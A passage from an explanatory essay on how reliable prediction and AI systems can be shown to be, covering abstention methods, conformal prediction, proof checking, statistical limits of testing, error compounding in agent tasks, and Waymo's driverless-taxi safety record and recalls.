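Developers can also train a model to decline by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that such models did better than a simple threshold mainly because the training had improved their answers. The models were hardly better at identifying their wrong answers than a threshold with a good confidence estimate. The researchers also explain why how often models answer and how often they are right can't alone show which one abstains better. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right gives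 far fewer wrong answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for choosing a confidence threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The method tests thresholds on questions with known answers and calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate for each. It then selects the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target. If a model answers 600 questions at some threshold and gets 12 wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.2%, so the threshold meets a 5% target but not a 3% one. The guarantee holds for future questions only if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

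### Answering only when a mistake is impossible

Under strong assumptions, a classifier can avoid every mistake by abstaining on some cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume that the labels contain no noise and that the developers have a set of rules that includes the correct one. Several of these rules may fit all the training examples, and the classifier answers a new case only if all the rules that fit agree on it. The correct rule is among them, so every answer the classifier gives is right.

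If the correct rule is a cut-off on a continuous scale, the cut-off rules that fit the training data disagree only about readings between the highest healthy value and the lowest diseased one. With 1,000 training patients spread evenly over the scale, this gap contains about 0.2% of new patients on average. A classifier that puts its cut-off in the middle of the gap has an average error rate of about 0.05%. If it instead abstains on every patient in the gap, it makes no errors.

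El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no method that guarantees zero error can answer more often than this one. For a finite list of rules, the share of cases the method declines is at most roughly the number of rules divided by the number of examples, and some tasks come close to this limit. With a million rules, guaranteeing an answer rate of 99% could therefore take on the order of 100 million examples, whereas guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% without abstention took 1,843. The numbers differ because the method declines to answer if even one remaining rule disagrees with the others.

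With infinitely many rules, the classifier may never answer. Suppose two blood values place every patient on a circle, the rules are all the straight lines that could divide the healthy from the diseased, and all patients so far are healthy. A line can always separate a new point on the circle from all the earlier ones, so some rule that fits the data labels the new patient diseased. The classifier therefore declines to answer for every new patient, however many it has trained on. For some other data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the answer rate approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

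The program can decide whether to answer without listing all the remaining lines. It adds the new patient to the training data labeled as healthy and checks whether some line still separates the two classes, then repeats this with the patient labeled as diseased. If a line exists in both cases, the program abstains.

This certainty depends on the assumptions being true. In the blood clinic, where the curves overlap, almost certainly no cut-off will fit a large training sample, so the method will have no rules left to compare. If the correct rule isn't in the set, the remaining rules can all give the same wrong answer. For example, with the disease that can either raise or lower a hormone, the diseased patients in a small training sample might all have raised levels. Every cut-off that fits the sample would then label someone with a very low level healthy.

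### Abstaining when the inputs change

If a hospital trains a program only on adults and 5% of its new patients are children, no program that must answer every case can guarantee an error rate below 2.5%. A program that may decline to answer some cases can guarantee a lower rate. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantee for arbitrary changes in the inputs, even when an opponent who knows the whole program picks the new inputs.

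*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a guarantee for a program that can decline to answer. For any chosen ε above zero, with high probability, the program gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of new cases and declines to answer on at most a share ε of cases like those in training. The program needs labelled training cases, unlabelled new cases, and a set of rules that has a finite VC dimension and includes the correct rule.

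The guarantee doesn't determine how many new cases the program will answer, since those cases may have nothing in common with the training data. The share it declines is at most ε plus the distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. For the hospital, this distance is 5%. With an ε of 1%, the program misjudges at most 1% of new patients and declines at most 6%. If all the new patients were children, it could decline every one without breaking the guarantee.

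Goldwasser and colleagues' method starts with an ordinary classifier. It then searches, much like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, for other rules that agree with this classifier on the training cases but disagree with it on new ones, and declines the disputed cases. Kalai and Kanade's method needs a less powerful search. For the cases that the classifier labels healthy, it trains a detector to pick out new ones that clearly differ from the training cases. It does the same for the cases labelled diseased, and declines any case that either detector picks out. Earlier detectors of unfamiliar inputs learned only from known cases, whereas this method also uses unlabelled examples of the new ones.

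These guarantees require the correct labelling rule to stay the same. They fail when the laboratory's new chemical changes the correct label for some readings. Those readings were common in training, so the program would not decline them.

A learner can also decline a whole new setting instead of individual cases. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled new ones, and either provides a classifier or rejects the new setting. It must accept if the training and new inputs have the same distribution, so it can't reject everything. If it accepts, the usual guarantee is that the classifier's error rate in use is at most λ plus the lowest training error of any rule in the set, plus a small margin. As before, λ is the smallest sum of training error and error in use that any one rule achieves.

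The stricter condition by which Stavropoulos removes the training error from this guarantee is called shift multiaccuracy. For every rule *f* in the set, the classifier *h* must satisfy

share of new cases on which *h* and *f* disagree ≤ training error of *f* + ε.

Developers can estimate both sides of the condition without new labels. Let *f* be the rule that achieves λ. On new cases, *h* can be wrong only where it disagrees with *f* or where *f* is wrong. The condition limits the disagreement to *f*'s training error plus ε. Adding *f*'s error on new cases shows that *h*'s error there is at most λ + ε.

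Acceptance still doesn't show that the error rate is low, because λ remains unknown. Suppose every label flips while the distribution of readings stays the same. The learner has to accept, but a classifier that was almost perfect in training is now wrong almost every time. The guarantee still holds, but only because λ has risen to 100%.

### Conformal prediction

A program can list several possible answers instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, does this with a guaranteed error rate, where an error means that the correct answer is missing from the list.

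Take the program that labels chest scans as healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis, and suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of 20%. It sets aside nine scans with known diagnoses that played no part in training. For each one, it calculates a score, which is one minus the probability the program gave to the correct label. In order, the scores are

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

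With *n* scores and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is position 8, so the threshold is 0.70. For a new scan, the program lists every label that would score at most 0.70, meaning those with a probability of at least 30%. If it gives pneumonia 50%, tuberculosis 35% and healthy 15%, the list is "pneumonia or tuberculosis".

The guarantee requires the new scan and the other nine to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new scan's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the correct label is on the list. This works even for a very bad program, although its lists will be long. Scans drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. If the scanner changes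 partway through, the scans from before and after the change are not exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Guaranteeing a lower error rate requires more scans. For 5%, the position would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the program has to list every label. For 0.1%, it needs at least 999 scans before it can leave any label off a list. To guarantee an error rate of zero without further assumptions, it would have to list every label every time.

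A hospital might treat a list with one label as an answer and a longer list as an abstention, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the single-label answers alone. In a task with two classes, a list with both labels can't be wrong. So if half the lists contain one label, half contain both, and 20% of all lists are wrong, then 40% of the single-label answers are wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 90% of patients are adults, a program can meet a 10% error rate by being right about every adult and wrong about every child. The hospital could calibrate separately on children, but it can't do the same for each individual patient. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for numerical predictions from continuous inputs, a method that guaranteed its error rate at each input, whatever the distribution, would have to give ranges of infinite average length. The same exact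 input almost never occurs twice, so the data can't show how outcomes vary at that input. Learning from similar patients requires an assumption about how alike their outcomes are.

### Conformal prediction under drift

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published an adaptive version that doesn't need exchangeable data. After each case, the program receives the correct label and adjusts α:

next α = current α + γ × (target − error),

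where the error is 1 if the list missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045, which makes the next lists longer. A correct list raises α by 0.0005. The changes balance when one list in ten is wrong.

If α falls below zero, the program lists every label and can't miss, so α stops falling. Since α stays within narrow limits, the misses can't get far ahead of the target. For any sequence of cases whatever, the average error over *T* cases differs from the target by at most

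(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γ*T*),

where α₁ is the starting value. Starting from 10%, the bound is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000.

This limits the long-run error rate but doesn't prevent any particular error. After a sudden change, the program could miss 23 patients in a row before α fell below zero. A program could also meet the target without using the scans, by listing every label for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth. If the hospital set the target to zero, α could never rise, and after about 20 misses the program would list every label for every later patient.

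The method also needs prompt labels, which a hospital that predicts suicide attempts within a year doesn't have.

### Checking answers

Sometimes a system can check an answer before giving it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but multiplication quickly confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A system that gives only answers accepted by a sound checker is never wrong, however unreliable the program that proposes them. If only 1% of a program's attempts are right, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including a right one, and the checker rejects the wrong ones.

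Proof checkers can verify a system's answers in mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs that Lean had checked. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, the proof's correctness does not depend on how often the system usually makes errors.

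Soundness matters most on hard problems, where few attempts are right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof but also one in every thousand wrong proofs. If 1% of the attempts are right, about 9% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If only 0.01% of the attempts are right, about 91% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

Most everyday checks are unsound, meaning they can accept wrong answers. A computer program can pass all its tests and still fail on some other input. Two people can also agree on a wrong reading of a medical scan. If each must label scans healthy or diseased, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only about 0.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But the second reader's agreement provides no extra assurance if both overlook the same tumours.

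Even a sound checker can approve a program that doesn't do what its developer wanted. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists but formally requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Floridi (2025) points out in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* that programs verified in Coq, another proof assistant, are correct relative to their specifications. Someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

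A prediction system may also find no proof. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Other statements have proofs that are too long to find. Checking therefore prevents wrong answers but forces the prediction system to leave some questions unanswered.

Most prediction tasks have no sound checker. Nothing in a scan confirms a diagnosis the way multiplying the factors confirms a factorization. A biopsy might confirm it, but a hospital that biopsied every patient would have little need for the program's diagnoses.

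### Does certainty rule out breadth?

Calculators are reliable within a narrow range of tasks, while chatbots respond to almost any text and make mistakes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi conjectures that this trade-off is universal. Floridi defines the certainty of a system M as

C(M) = 1 − the highest probability of error on any single input,

and its scope as

S(M) = K(I) + K(O).

I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a complete description of an object. The conjecture is that there is a constant *k* between 0 and 1 such that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

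C(M) × S(M) ≤ *k*.

A system with perfect certainty would then have a scope of at most *k*, and any system with a larger scope would make errors that no amount of training could remove. In support, Floridi cites the no-free-lunch theorems, the sample bounds of learning theory and the difficulty of verifying complex software. He leaves open whether the inequality can be proved, and suspects it is an empirical regularity.

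One of Generoso Immediato's two critiques, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), objects that engineers can't use the formula because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. It also argues that a system's certainty and scope depend on who supervises it and where they use it, as well as on the machine itself.

*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproves the published inequality. In one standard version of Kolmogorov complexity, every description takes at least one bit, so the scope of any system is at least 2. For a calculator that is always right, the product of certainty and scope is therefore at least 2, which exceeds *k* because *k* is below 1. For the other standard version, Immediato chooses a finite set of outputs whose shortest description is very long, and a system that gives the specified answer to every input. This system's certainty is 1 and its scope can be as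 large as one likes, so the inequality would fail even with a larger constant.

The disproof is valid, but such a system could be just a table of correct answers. Floridi never defined "sufficiently expressive", so he could still try to exclude tables. His measures would be harder to defend. A program of a few lines could print every possible text of up to a thousand characters, given enough time. The set of short messages that a chatbot accepts therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity, while a random list of a million part numbers has a high one. His measure of certainty is also very coarse, because a deterministic system has a certainty of zero whether it is wrong about one possible image or all of them.

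The informal idea is more plausible, because developers can usually prove more about a system with a narrow, precisely specified task. Floridi suggests combining such systems with broader ones. For example, a self-driving car might have a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets camera images. The proof would cover how the car brakes under stated conditions, but not whether the network detects a pedestrian.

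A program that gives only Lean-checked proofs can attempt problems from almost any part of mathematics without ever giving an invalid proof, as long as it can decline to answer. Floridi's formula doesn't allow for declining, because it requires an output for every input and counts "I don't know" as an error unless that is the specified answer.

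## How could near-perfect reliability be shown?

Without a sound checker, evidence that a system almost never fails usually has to come from running it many times and counting the failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance is about 5% when *np* is 3, and smaller when *np* is larger. So if *n* trials produce no failures, either the failure rate is below 3/*n* or a result with a chance of about 5% or less has occurred. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

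A clean test of 500 scans therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 0.6%, but nothing stronger. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million clean trials, and more if any of them fail:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

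A system that only just meets the target will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. If its failure rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is still only 74%.

The trials must also be a random sample of the conditions of use, and any distribution shift after the test makes the limit unreliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of an operating system, which can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Changing the program also restarts the count of trials, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The only way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

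### Where testing runs out

Airliner safety standards require that catastrophic failures occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for such reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

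Finding and removing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment where repairs had cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to below 0.1% by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. The faults that cause frequent errors tend to be found first, so those that remain rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

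They also calculate that, for someone who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance of it running another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand, and a 95% chance of another 53.

Airlines nevertheless fly aircraft that meet the standard, because engineers have other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suppose that a thorough examination of the design has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next *n* is then at most about 1.3%, instead of 50%. But most of this assurance comes from the examination, because the engineers already thought before any testing that there was at most a 5% chance that the system would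 ever fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such an examination is currently infeasible for machine learning, because nobody understands a trained network's inner workings well enough. Like Floridi, they recommend combining the network with simpler components that engineers can verify, and they want systems to rely on the network as little as possible.

Cheap computing has made it possible to run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* but note that other doubts then matter more. A billion simulated trials are weak evidence if the simulator leaves out floods, or if the program that marks the answers makes mistakes.

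Test driving has the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the American rate as about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. The random error in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human drivers' rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer.

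### How small error rates add up

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps in a task, as it does with the number of statements in a biography. If all *k* steps must succeed and each fails independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
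| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

To complete 99% of 1,000-step tasks, a system can make no more than about one error per 100,000 steps. Testers could show this with about 300,000 steps without an error. A flight computer must be much more reliable. It processes ten inputs per second, or 360,000 on a ten-hour flight, and Butler and Finelli calculate that it must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

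These figures change if errors depend on one another. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task contains one error on average. If every task has exactly one error, they all fail. If all the errors instead fall in one task out of every thousand, perhaps because the system misunderstood the instructions, 99.9% of tasks succeed.

Correction can help even more. Suppose a system makes an error in one of every 1,000 steps, and a check catches 99% of those errors in time for the system to redo the step correctly. The error rate falls to one in 100,000 steps, and the share of 1,000-step tasks that succeed rises from 37% to 99%.

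Checks help less when errors coincide, as when two readers overlook the same tumours. Suppose three programs vote on each answer, and each is wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.03%. Now suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each program gets half of those wrong and all the others right. The majority is also wrong on half of the hard inputs, or 1% overall, which is no better than a single program. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which combining separately written programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

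AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, show why a single success rate isn't enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62.5% on spreadsheet questions, cited in the first section, counts only questions it answered correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have a 39% chance of answering any given question correctly ten times in a row. If it instead always failed the same questions and always got the rest right, it would still answer 62.5% of them correctly ten times in a row, and users could learn which questions to avoid.

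In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from earlier in 2026, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 older models on two sets of agent tasks. Besides accuracy, they measured such things as whether an agent behaved consistently when it repeated a task. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models' reliability may have improved more, but a higher average score wouldn't be enough to show that.

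### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas and reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault.

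| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company did the analysis itself, but it has to report such crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data.

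The figure for human injury crashes includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The human drivers in this comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, according to Kalra and Paddock, so sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

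Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles from the earlier calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and an unchanged system. The company says it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates, and its total combines miles from all its software releases. If one release covered 30 million miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

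A new software release can cause failures that earlier releases did not. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo taxis that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The software was designed to avoid blocking buses, and this design had caused no such problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a correctly stopped taxi as an obstruction. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated them all by 17 November 2025.

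In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem, because most of the violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Another recall, of 3,791 vehicles, followed a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty taxi detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo first responded by keeping its taxis away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely, which is a form of abstention.

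Freeway construction zones have been a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo taxis entered closed or active work zones, seven of them on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways. In November, after more such incidents, California barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It issued a new recall for closed freeway lanes, for which it had no remedy yet, and another for intersections where officers direct traffic.

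Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus failure or the closed freeway lanes, so those failures don't count toward the crash rates in the table. The freeway failures also happened on roads that the comparison leaves out. The taxis can therefore have a much better crash record than human drivers on city streets and still repeatedly make mistakes that most drivers would avoid.

### Should people be the standard?

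Comparing a system with people is useful mainly because people are usually the alternative. If a driverless taxi crashes less often than the human driver it replaces, its passengers are better off, even if it still crashes sometimes. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

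The public may demand more than that. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

Another objection is that an error rate counts all mistakes equally. People tend to make mistakes on cases that other people also find hard, so colleagues know roughly where to check. A program's mistakes can be much stranger. For example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A program that read scans with half as many mistakes as doctors could still do more harm if it sometimes missed enormous tumours. This objection is weaker when the comparison measures harm directly, as Waymo's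 injury figures do, because it already includes strange mistakes that hurt people.

Copies of one program can also fail together. If 4,000 human drivers each have a 0.1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given night, about four will make it on average. If 4,000 taxis share software with a 0.1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is the same, but all of them fail on about one night in a thousand. The seven taxis that entered work zones on the same day are a small example. Such clusters also weaken the statistical evidence, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. But an update can reach a whole fleet within days, whereas human drivers have to learn separately.

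People and machines can also work together, and then it helps if they make different mistakes. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings.

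Those later cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. For every 100 of them in the group without AI, there were 88 in the group with it. On the same scale, the detection rates imply that screening found about 282 cancers without AI and 363 with it. If the number found later had stayed at 100, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised the detection rate to 78.4%. Some of those extra cancers might have surfaced years later or never caused harm, so the rise in detection doesn't measure how much the women benefited. The trial tested radiologists using AI, not AI alone, and they still missed about one cancer in five.
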